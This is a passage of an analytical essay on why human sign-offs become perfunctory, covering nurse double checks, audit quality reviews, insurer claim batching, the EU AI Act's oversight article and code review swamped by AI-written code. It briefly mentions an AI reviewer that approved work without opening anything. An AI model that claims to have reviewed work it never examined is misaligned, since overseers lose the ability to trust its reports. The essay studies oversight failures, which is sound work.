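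In 2016, trained observers shadowed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required independent double checks for most medicines. It listed what each nurse had to verify and barred the nurses from sharing details that could influence each other's checks. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

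| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a complete double check | 3,332 (93.5%) | 416 (26.4%) |
| Independent double checks | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |

Where the policy required a double check, nurses nearly always did one, but only 1.0% of doses received an independent check and 92.5% received a primed one. The researchers classed a check as primed if the nurses shared information at even one step, so the 92.5% includes some fairly careful checks. Errors were about as common with a double check as without one. The error rates are high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, apart from wrong timing.

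After the researchers adjusted for differences between the nurses, patients and circumstances, a required double check was associated with 11% lower odds of an error. This difference was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which the researchers estimated would add up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

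When nurses chose to double-check a medicine that did not require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower, and the difference was significant. This might suggest that checking works when people want an answer. A nurse who is confused by a dose asks the second nurse a question, whereas one who is following a rule may only need a second signature.

An observational study cannot settle this, because the nurses decided which doses to check. They were more likely to request an optional check when they were not multitasking, and less rushed nurses may also prepare medicines more carefully. The researchers adjusted for 13 recorded factors but could not record how careful or doubtful a nurse felt about each dose. The bias could also run the other way if nurses asked for checks on the doses they found hardest, in which case the figures would understate how much the checks helped.

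The same problem affects the required checks. Only 231 of those doses had no complete double check, and nurses may have skipped the check when a dose looked especially safe. If so, double checks could prevent errors even though the two groups had similar error rates. To find out, researchers would have to assign doses to single or double checks at random.

The study also cannot show that priming caused the poor results, because the researchers had too few independent checks to analyse separately and combined them with the primed ones. Nearly all the optional checks were also primed, yet they were associated with fewer errors. If the optional checks did prevent errors, a second person who has already heard the answer can still be useful.

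Some nurses may also see a problem and stay silent. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses do or do not follow double-checking rules. Workload, interruptions and the lack of an available colleague got in the way, and some nurses thought the check unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues also note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. This differs from loafing because a junior nurse may have checked thoroughly and found the error. Asking them to look harder would not help if they are afraid to speak up.

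### Whether a second checker is worth having

*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) is the best direct comparison of the two kinds of checking. In the study, 198 participants worked in pairs for 32 minutes to spot trains on the wrong route. Independent checking was associated with more accurate answers than collaborative checking. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine them, as a reviewer of code or a contract usually must. Interruptions were not associated with performance.

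These results favour keeping checkers apart when an organisation uses two. They do not show that two are better than one, because the experiment only compared ways for pairs to work. In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. None found that two people detected errors better than one.

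The hospital evidence is more mixed. Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and rated three as good quality. One of these linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the double-check rule. Only three of the 13 studies described whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Much of the evidence that double checks fail may therefore come from primed checks.

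A second person did help in some studies. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single or double checks in a simulation with deliberate medication errors. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs detected errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. The numbers are small, and most pairs in both groups missed the errors. The second nurse sometimes made matters worse by hurrying the first or falsely reassuring them when they raised a concern.

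*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. That is a 29% reduction, but the comparison's researchers questioned whether so small a difference mattered to patients. Doctors may benefit more from checking each other's work. ACEP Now's *Cross checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events* reports that systematic cross-checking reduced medical errors in a randomised trial in emergency departments. One doctor commonly manages a patient alone there, so a second doctor has more to add than a reviewer who repeats a check someone has just done.

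The instructions given to a second checker may matter as much as the checker's independence. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to check that medicines were for the right patient. Nurses caught 80% of wrong-patient errors when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identifiers, and 15% when it did not. Skitka's "Verify" message had no such effect, but it did not say what to compare.

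## Organisations reward the signature more than the check

According to the institutional explanation, sign-offs become empty because a signature is quicker and more visible than a careful check. A checklist that makes a nurse compare patient identifiers takes time on every dose, and the mistakes it prevents go unnoticed. A second signature takes a moment and appears in the record straight away. A manager, insurer or regulator can see within minutes whether a form has its signatures, but not how carefully anyone read it. A reviewer who reads closely holds up the queue and gets no more credit than one who skims. Organisations can therefore end up with plenty of signatures and little checking even if their reviewers are neither bored nor counting on a colleague to catch mistakes.

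Poor checking can also improve an organisation's figures. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe. If V is the number of items, p the chance that an item contains an error and d the detection rate, they observe V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). The careful reader in the earlier example reported 15 of 20 faults. If that reader starts to skim and catches only 25%, they log 5 faults and the other 15 go out. Until some of those 15 cause visible trouble, a manager sees fewer faults and faster work.

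### Why the two-signature rule survives

The Sydney study in the previous section found that nurses nearly always completed required double checks but almost never did them independently. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) examines why such a rule survives. One of the researchers, a children's pharmacist, spent 230 hours observing three children's wards in the north of England between 2020 and 2022, and the team also drew on interviews with staff and parents.

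Two registered nurses had to sign for most medicines, and hospital policy called for independent checks. In practice, one nurse would hold up a bottle and name the drug and the volume, and the other would say yes or no. Sutherland and colleagues call this "performative at best". Nurses lacked the time and staff to do more, and some thought doing more was pointless. One asked why they should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts.

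Nurses' tiredness or distraction does less to explain the managers' part in this. A nurse responsible for medication safety said that no law required two nurses to check oral medicines. Staff had asked the children's service whether it wanted to drop the requirement, and it had refused at once. Some interviews suggested that the policy met the organisation's need for control more than any concern of the people doing the work.

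At one of the hospitals, managers had also introduced barcode scanning, partly to enforce the second check. Printers failed, medicine smeared the labels and colleagues borrowed the laptops, so nurses overrode the system and signed by hand. A pharmacy manager said the hospital should drop a system that didn't work, but that some ward managers liked having its data.

Doctors described a similar habit in the way staff wrote patients' notes. Guidelines called for staff to refer unclear orders to the prescriber, so a nurse would tell a doctor and write "Doctor informed". The doctor, who often knew no more about the problem, might then ask the nurse what to do. The note recorded that someone had escalated the problem, whether or not anyone had solved it.

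Refusing to drop the rule may still have been sensible. The Sydney figures were too uncertain to rule out a worthwhile benefit from required double checks, and Sutherland and colleagues did not measure whether the checks prevented errors. But a manager has reason to keep the rule even if it does nothing. A manager who abolishes a safeguard will have to explain that decision if a child then comes to harm, whereas nobody has to explain leaving an ineffective one in place.

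### Countersigning a trainee and an AI draft

Medicine also relies on countersignatures, in which a senior doctor signs a trainee's work. Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, pays teaching doctors for care that trainees help to deliver, but only if the teaching doctor takes part. Its claims manual long listed entries that would not count as evidence of this, including a countersignature alone, "Agree with above" and "Seen and agree". According to the manual, such entries made it impossible to tell whether the teaching doctor had been present, had evaluated the patient or had been involved in the plan of care.

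Medicare had recognised that a signature does not prove a check, but its remedy was mostly to ask for a longer statement. The manual's examples of acceptable entries included statements that the doctor had seen and evaluated the patient, discussed the case with the trainee and agreed with the findings. It also let doctors insert their statement with a macro, which enters stored text at a keystroke, as long as the record contained some details specific to the patient. Since 2019, a trainee or nurse has been able to record the teaching doctor's presence instead. The wording has some value because a false statement of presence is easier to prosecute than a vague "agree", but a patient can learn little from it about how closely the senior doctor looked at the trainee's reasoning.

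Doctors now do something similar for software. Many American health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and a doctor reads each draft before sending it. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 practising primary care doctors a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors missed the errors, and 35% to 45% sent the draft unedited.

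The experiment was small, and it did not show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made writing every reply themselves. Automation bias could also explain the result without any institutional incentive. But a hospital that introduces drafts to save time gives its doctors a reason not to check them, because comparing every draft with the patient's chart uses up some of the time saved. A patient who receives the message under the doctor's name cannot tell whether the doctor checked it.

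### Denying claims in batches

Money, like delay, can be a reason to skip a check. In ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) investigated how Cigna, a large American health insurer, refused payment for certain tests and procedures. Under insurance laws and regulations in many states, a doctor is expected to examine a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna used a program to check whether the patient's diagnosis was on the company's list of acceptable diagnoses for the procedure. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject a whole batch without opening any patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting fifty rejections took about ten seconds.

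ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. A patient could still receive an unexpected bill.

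Part of Cigna's defence is reasonable. If a claim fails only because its code is not on a list, a doctor who reads the file may have little to add. The insurer could then say openly that a program rejected the claim, and make it easy to correct the code or appeal. A doctor's signature suggests that someone used medical judgement, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. This case fits the institutional explanation better than the other cases do, because the process allowed doctors to sign without ever seeing the files. Their attention had not gradually lapsed.

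### How an audit collects its signatures

Auditors probably document their approvals more carefully than people in any other field discussed here. For example, a staff auditor, often a recent graduate, might test whether a company's reported sales are real by comparing a sample of invoices with delivery records and payments. The auditor writes up the results in the workpapers, the file of evidence behind the audit, and signs them. A manager reads the workpapers, sends back questions and signs once the staff have answered them. The engagement partner, who leads the audit, concentrates on the riskiest matters, such as whether the company recorded sales too early, and decides what opinion the firm will give.

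The last stage is the engagement quality review. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American public companies, sets out the rules in *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023). The reviewer is usually another partner, who cannot have led that client's audit in either of the previous two years and cannot make decisions for the audit team. The reviewer evaluates the team's most important judgements by talking to its lead partner and other members and by reading their documentation. The firm may let the client use the audit report only after the reviewer gives "concurring approval".

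Each stage is further from the original evidence. The staff auditor handles the invoices, the manager reads an account of them, and the quality reviewer reads selected papers and hears the team explain its conclusions. So the quality reviewer, although independent of the team, is primed by its explanation. The quality review can still expose a conclusion that the paperwork does not support, but it is less suited to finding an invoice that the staff auditor misread or never opened.

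PCAOB inspectors re-examine a sample of finished audits to see what the reviewers missed. In 2022, they criticised quality reviews at 86 of the 207 firms they inspected, or 42%, up from 37% in 2020. The PCAOB called the trend "troubling", though some of the changes behind it involved very few firms. Among the six largest American networks, for example, the rate rose by 33 percentage points because inspectors criticised three firms instead of one.

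In 82% of the written criticisms from 2021 and 2022, reviewers had missed deficiencies in the audit that inspectors later found. Firms had usually produced the review and its signature. Only 5% of the criticisms involved a firm that had skipped the review altogether, and 6% involved a missing approval.

That 82% is a share of the reviews that inspectors had already criticised, so it does not measure how often reviewers miss faults. The PCAOB does not report how many faults reviewers caught before an audit went out, and its inspectors do not choose a representative sample of audits. The figures show that many reviewers missed deficiencies in audits they approved, but not whether they skimmed the file, misunderstood it or trusted a fellow partner.

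Later inspections offer better evidence that institutions can affect checking. The most serious inspection finding is that a firm signed an audit opinion without enough evidence to support it. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), the share of inspected audits with such a finding fell from 46% in 2023 to an estimated 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% at the four biggest firms. The PCAOB staff credit several changes at the larger firms, including closer supervision and review, more training and more in-person work. Because inspectors look at the evidence behind a signature, firms have a reason to improve more than their paperwork. But the firms made these changes together, so the contribution of closer review is unknown.

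In the 2025 inspections, the rate at the four biggest firms fell to 8%, a drop that was larger than the previous one and harder to interpret. Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, reports that the regulator's staff saw continued improvement across a broad range of firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) raises the possibility that the inspectors or the board became more lenient, though the audits may really have improved. Extending the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%, and the commentator put the odds that chance explained the year's improvement at about 1 in 14,000. In the meantime, the government had replaced most of the regulator's board and cut its budget and staff.

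The commentator admits that the second explanation is speculative, because the inspection process is confidential. The PCAOB's own reports are approved through a review that outsiders cannot see.

### Three approvals within seconds

BF Borgers, an audit firm in Colorado, appeared to follow this whole process but skipped most of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud in May 2024. The SEC (2024) found that, at Borgers's direction, staff had copied workpapers from earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as new work. The files described planning meetings that never took place and falsely stated that both Borgers, as engagement partner, and a quality reviewer had approved the work.

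Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* reports that BF Borgers used audit software that let people sign workpapers electronically. Borgers gave one staff member several usernames, and that person signed as the staff auditor, the engagement partner and the quality reviewer within seconds.

| Stage | What the file recorded | What the SEC found |
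|---|---|---|
| Planning | A meeting about the client's business and risks | In many cases, no meeting |
| Audit work | New workpapers for the current period | Old workpapers with new dates |
| Engagement partner | Reviewed and approved | A staff member signed under the partner's username |
| Quality reviewer | Reviewed and approved | The same staff member signed under another username |

The firm did no quality review of its work for at least 1,625 public filings and disclosures, or at least 75% of those that relied on that work between January 2021 and June 2023. Borgers and the firm agreed to pay a total of $14 million and to be permanently suspended from practising before the SEC, without admitting or denying its findings.

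This was alleged fraud, so it would be unfair to treat it as typical of reviewers who sign too quickly, but it does show how little a full set of approvals can prove. A client or investor who saw the audit report could not have known that one person had made all three approvals. The software, however, had recorded them only seconds apart, too close together for three real reviews. Anyone who examined the times as well as the names would have had good reason to ask questions.

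The firm's workload was another warning. PCAOB inspectors found that the firm had grown from 80 public-company audit clients in 2019 to 168 by the start of the 2021 inspection, without a matching increase in partners. One engagement partner was responsible for 147 audits. One quality reviewer had 103 and another had 74. With about 250 working days in a year, the reviewer with 103 would have had less than two and a half days for each audit, even with no other duties.

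### The moral crumple zone

The SEC punished the owner, who had arranged the false approvals. In other cases, the blame falls on whoever was closest to the failure, even if that person had little chance of preventing it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, a human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the machine and the organisation behind it.

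One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but the light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. They misread the state of the reactor and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Much of the blame fell on them, although the control panel had not shown the valve's actual position.

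A reviewer of AI output can be in the same position. The human reviewer in the login case had no indication that the AI reviewer hadn't opened anything. If customers had sued, the company could have pointed to the human reviewer's approval. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of overseeing AI agents now falls almost entirely on their users. Developers tell users to check the output and watch for mistakes, but provide few of the tools needed to do it well.

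"Crumple zone" is a better description of someone who takes the blame if that person lacked the information, time or authority to act differently. The human reviewer could have opened the file, and a company can fairly expect reviewers to do so when they have time. A doctor with a full inbox, no easy view of the chart and a target for response times is close to being a crumple zone, but the term wouldn't fit if the same doctor had all the necessary information and an hour to spare.

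An arrangement like this gives an organisation a reason to keep its weak checks. A human signature protects the company when something goes wrong, even if the signer rarely catches anything. Making the check real would cost money, slow the work down, and create a record of known problems that a lawyer might later use against the company. No source discussed here measures how often organisations reason like this, and many keep human reviewers because they believe the reviewers help.

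### What Article 14 asks of a person

Lawmakers could prevent crumple zones by requiring that overseers have real control, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act goes some way towards this. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to judge whether someone can repay a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate in each case, the people in charge must be able to:

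- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

A separate provision, Article 26, requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's member states and Parliament agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

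Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately, which rules out a primed check. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. People could therefore act on some of the most consequential matches without a second check.

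An inspector can test some of these requirements directly, such as whether the stop control works and whether the overseer can reverse a decision without someone else's approval. Staying aware of automation bias is much harder to verify, because awareness is a state of mind. A company could produce a warning in the user manual, a training certificate and a form on which each overseer confirms that they understand the risk. All three could be genuine while the overseer accepts everything the system recommends. Skitka's second experiment showed that teaching people about the bias need not reduce their omission errors.

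To tell whether an overseer is really checking, an inspector has to see what the overseer did in cases where the system was wrong and the correct answer is known. An override rate cannot show this, for the same reason that an approval rate cannot. That would test whether people resist automation bias, which matters more than whether they know about it. Neither article requires such a test, a minimum time for each decision, or a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

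In fairness, Article 14 is mainly about how developers build a system, and it requires them only to make awareness possible. A regulator can check this by inspecting the interface, the instructions and the training, and a developer could test its interface on real users before selling the system. But the most natural evidence of compliance is paperwork, and if the institutional explanation is right, organisations will produce it. Mitchell and colleagues make a related criticism of governance frameworks in general, which list what overseers must be able to do but include little on whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

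### What a signature is still good for

Defenders of signatures can accept most of this and still want to keep them. A signature identifies who was responsible, so that person cannot later deny having had a part in the decision. It also gives a reluctant employee a clear moment to refuse. Many people who would ignore a colleague's carelessness would hesitate to sign a statement they knew was false.

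Signatures also make misconduct easier to prove. If BF Borgers had only failed to review its audits, investigators would have had to argue about how much review was enough. Because the files recorded approvals by named people, the SEC could show that those records were false. In a less extreme example, the PCAOB published a case in June 2023 against a quality reviewer who had approved several audit reports without properly evaluating the teams' main judgements. The required approval made it clear that this evaluation was the reviewer's job.

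The deterrent still depends on someone checking the signed work and acting on what they find. Hamilton & Associates Law Group reports that PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in all seven of the BF Borgers audits they examined for a 2017 report, in eight of nine in 2019 and in all eleven in 2022. The PCAOB suspended one former auditor of the firm in 2019 and barred another in 2022 over earlier audits. Despite the signing requirement and the repeated inspection findings, the firm kept taking on clients during much of this time, and the SEC did not shut it out of the market until May 2024.

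Deterrence also works better against people who know they are doing wrong than against people who have stopped looking. Under the audit rules, a quality reviewer may approve a report if they are "not aware of a significant engagement deficiency". On its own, this condition would reward reviewers for looking at less. The rules therefore also require the reviewer to have worked with "due professional care". But a signature cannot show whether the reviewer took that care, and a reviewer who skims a file and finds nothing can sign honestly.

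Some audit firms have tried to close this gap by rewarding or penalising quality reviewers according to what later inspections find in the audits they approved. This gives reviewers a reason to check well. It also makes it more important to give them enough time, since the threat of a penalty would not have helped a reviewer with 103 audits to read them all.

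## There is more to review than people can read

According to the capacity explanation, reviewers stop checking when they have more work than they have time to review, or when they can't understand it. This happens even to reviewers who are alert, work alone and answer for every mistake. On this view, a reviewer checks less carefully as the queue grows and more carefully as it shrinks, whatever their character or their employer's motives.

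Code review offers the fullest test of whether reviewers can keep up, because software teams have kept records of it for decades and AI agents have recently multiplied the amount of code to review.

### What code review was for

Code review began as a slow, labor-intensive procedure. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to inspection, a method Fagan published in 1976 and refined at IBM. A trained moderator led a small team through the code in a meeting, and the code could not proceed until the team had verified every correction. Fagan reported that inspections sometimes found up to 80% of errors before testing began. But a typical release of Lucent Technologies' telephone switch software needed about 1,500 of these meetings, according to Porter, each with four or more people.

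Starting in the 1990s, researchers found that people spotted most defects while preparing alone for the inspection meeting. Open-source projects showed that programmers in different countries could review each other's changes by email. Most teams now use pull requests or something similar. Inspection set aside hours for reading before anyone could approve the code, but pull requests don't, so reviewers fit them in between their own tasks.

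Programmers also review code for reasons other than finding faults. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft in 2012. Of these, 44% said their main reason was to find defects, and 39% said it was to improve the code by making it more readable and consistent so that others could maintain it. Smaller groups chose sharing knowledge or keeping the team aware of changes. All but one of the 17 people they interviewed described review as a way to learn.

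The reviews found fewer defects than the programmers hoped. Of 570 review comments, 29% suggested improvements to the code and only 14% concerned defects, mostly small slips in logic. Six comments raised a high-level fault and five a security problem. Bacchelli and Bird attribute this to how hard it is to understand someone else's change. The programmers said that finding defects required more understanding than anything else they did in a review, so a reviewer could have enough time to comment on style but too little to find a serious fault.

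### Size, speed and discussion

Several studies from before AI agents measured how reading speed affects what reviewers find. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers who had reviewed their own work. Review speed affected how many defects the developers removed, even after allowing for differences in ability. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or less, they found more than half of the defects in their code, so even a reviewer who keeps to that pace can miss a large share.

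AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco. Reviewers found far fewer defects per line when a change had more than 200 lines. The article advises against reading faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and concludes that anyone who reads more than 1,000 is probably not looking at the code. Conley, who summarised the longer write-up, was puzzled that reviewers found defects at a steady hourly rate regardless of the code's quality or their own experience.

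The company that sold Cisco its review software did this analysis, and the article leaves out the statistical methods. Defects found per line is also an ambiguous measure. If a developer renames something in 300 places, the change is long but contains few defects, and a reviewer can reasonably review it quickly.

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, looked for the effects of weak review in released software. They counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after four releases of three open-source projects. Whether someone had reviewed the changes was a poor guide to which components had defects. In one release of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, 87% of the components with defects had a review for every change, compared with 90% of all components.

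How changes were reviewed was more informative. McIntosh and colleagues looked at components in which every change had been reviewed, and had enough data to do this for three releases. In all three, components had more defects if more of their changes had been accepted without discussion. Approval at more than 200 lines an hour was associated with more defects in only one release. Review speed was measured from when the author uploaded the change, so the measure misses a reviewer who ignores a change for two days and then approves it in a minute.

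These are correlations, and neglect could explain some of them. For example, the parts of Qt that existed only to support an older version had almost no discussion, and their developers may also have written them less carefully.

Adding people to a review does not necessarily make up for hurried reading. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* reports a randomised experiment at Lucent in which researchers assigned one, two or four experienced developers to each of 88 inspections. The number of reviewers made no significant difference to how many defects they found. More reviewers would still help an overloaded team if they divided the queue instead of all reading the same code.

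### Three times as much code per developer

AI agents have put far more pressure on reviewers than these studies covered. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change people merged at the company had 105.9% more lines than a year earlier. The number of changes per developer each month also rose 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that rise. If the two increases cover the same changes, each developer now produces about 3.1 times as many lines a month (2.059 × 1.51).

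Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though Adams and colleagues do not give the figure. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

A team with too much to read can let changes wait or read them faster. Meta's figures show that more changes waited, but not whether reviewers read them less carefully. Adams and colleagues do not report how long reviewers spent per line or how many faults they found.

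Meta responded by giving people fewer changes to read. Its system, RADAR, first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. If a fixed script makes the same edit throughout the code, people approve the script once and its changes skip individual review. Other changes have to pass three kinds of check:

- Rules exclude sensitive areas, such as code that falls under financial reporting law. They also exclude any set of AI instructions whose changes have caused an incident in the previous 60 days.
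- A statistical model estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident. By default, a change by a human author must rank among the safest 5%. The limit is 20% for most AI sources and 50% for those with a good record.
- An AI reviewer reads the code. It accepts a change only if every part belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

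AI-written changes that pass then wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to finish with a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, takes this to mean 3.3 times faster, or about 70% less time.

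The safety figures do not show that RADAR reviews better than people. RADAR selects changes that look safe, so these would probably cause fewer incidents than other changes even if nobody reviewed them. Adams and colleagues add in a footnote that experts examined the incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is unclear, but if they mean that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, human review was also doing little to prevent incidents.

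Meta later made the safest 50% of changes eligible for RADAR, up from the safest 25%, and Adams and colleagues saw no sign of harm, though other rules may have changed at the same time. The researchers also did not measure whether people read the remaining changes more carefully once RADAR had shortened their queues, which would have directly tested the capacity explanation.

### Reviewed but only partly understood

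LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that …*, reports that 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies think their reviewers cannot keep up.

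| Statement about AI-written code | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Developers manually review most or all of it before merging | 82% |
| I understand its intent but not every detail | 58% |
| I mostly check that it runs and passes its tests | 11% |
| I am very confident that I understand it as well as human-written code | 26% |
| My organisation relies on AI agents to review code those agents wrote | 47% |

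Most of these organisations have kept human review, but many of their reviewers approve code they only partly understand. Some of this probably predates AI agents, since plenty of programmers would have admitted to missing details in a colleague's code, but the survey has no earlier figures to compare. The 47% overlaps with the 82%, since a person may look at a change after the agent has reviewed it.

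Figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, suggest that review has become slower and less thorough. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Faros's 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, which were 154% larger and took 91% longer to review. If reviewers spent all of that time reading, they spent a quarter less time on each line (1.91 ÷ 2.54 = 0.75). Some of it was probably waiting time, so the actual drop depends on how long pull requests sat waiting.

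Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites a later Faros finding that pull requests merged without any review rose 31.3%. Osmani thinks that nobody decided to stop reviewing, and that code began to go through unread because there was too much of it.

In public GitHub projects, by contrast, merging AI-written code without human review has become less common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of the AI-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. If this trend is general, the high share of unreviewed requests that Duma and colleagues found may partly reflect when they collected their sample.

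This is good evidence that more AI-written code need not lead to more unread merges, but weaker evidence that people read the code. In 40.1% of the AI-written requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had told the agent to write the code, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues warn that AI-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depending on whether that developer counts as independent.

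Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew in leading open-source AI projects. Reviewers may be skimming, or the code may need fewer corrections.

### Two hours a day and a queue that doubles

Suppose a reviewer spends two hours a day on reviews, in two sessions because concentration fades after about an hour. This is generous, since Houck reports that developers would like to spend about 7% of their time reviewing code, or 34 minutes of an eight-hour day. At Kemerer and Paulk's pace of 200 lines an hour, the reviewer can read 400 lines a day, with 18 seconds for each line, including any time to look up the surrounding code.

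Now suppose the queue grows, but the reviewer still has to decide on every change by the evening. Two hours is 7,200 seconds, so the time for each line is 7,200 divided by the number of lines:

| Lines to review each day | Seconds per line | Lines per hour | Hours needed at the careful pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 18 | 200 | 2 |
| 800 (double) | 9 | 400 | 4 |
| 1,244 (Meta's growth) | 5.8 | 622 | 6.2 |
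| 2,000 (five times) | 3.6 | 1,000 | 10 |

When the queue doubles, the reviewer reaches the lower end of AgileConnection's recommended speed limit. Growth like Meta's takes them well past it. With five times the code, they reach the pace at which AgileConnection would assume they are no longer looking.

The reviewer could also keep to 18 seconds a line and approve the rest unread. AgileConnection estimates that new code has at least 50 defects in every 1,000 lines, so the original 400 lines would contain about 20. If careful reading finds half of them, the reviewer catches 10 and misses 10. When the queue doubles, it contains about 40 defects and the reviewer still catches 10, so the number missed triples to 30. All the additional defects are in code that nobody has time to read.

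Fewer defects per line may not make up for having more code to review. If AI halved the number of defects per line but doubled the amount of code, there would still be 20 defects. The reviewer would read half the code, which contains 10 of them, and catch 5. The other 15 would get through, compared with 10 before.

These figures treat all lines as equally hard and risky. A sensible reviewer would spend longer on a login check than on a spelling correction, and might catch most of the serious faults in half the time.

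The calculation also depends on the deadline, which the organisation sets. With four hours a day, or permission to leave half the changes until the next day, the reviewer could keep reading carefully for a while. The capacity explanation therefore overlaps with the institutional one. A company that gives its developers coding agents without giving its reviewers more hours has decided how much time each line will get, even if Osmani is right that nobody decides to stop reviewing.

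### Too little time or too little knowledge

Four hours is enough only if the reviewer can judge the code at 18 seconds a line. Someone who doesn't know the system may not be able to judge it in any reasonable amount of time. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said they took longer to review unfamiliar files, and one added that "even then understanding isn't very deep". In the LeadDev survey, only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system.

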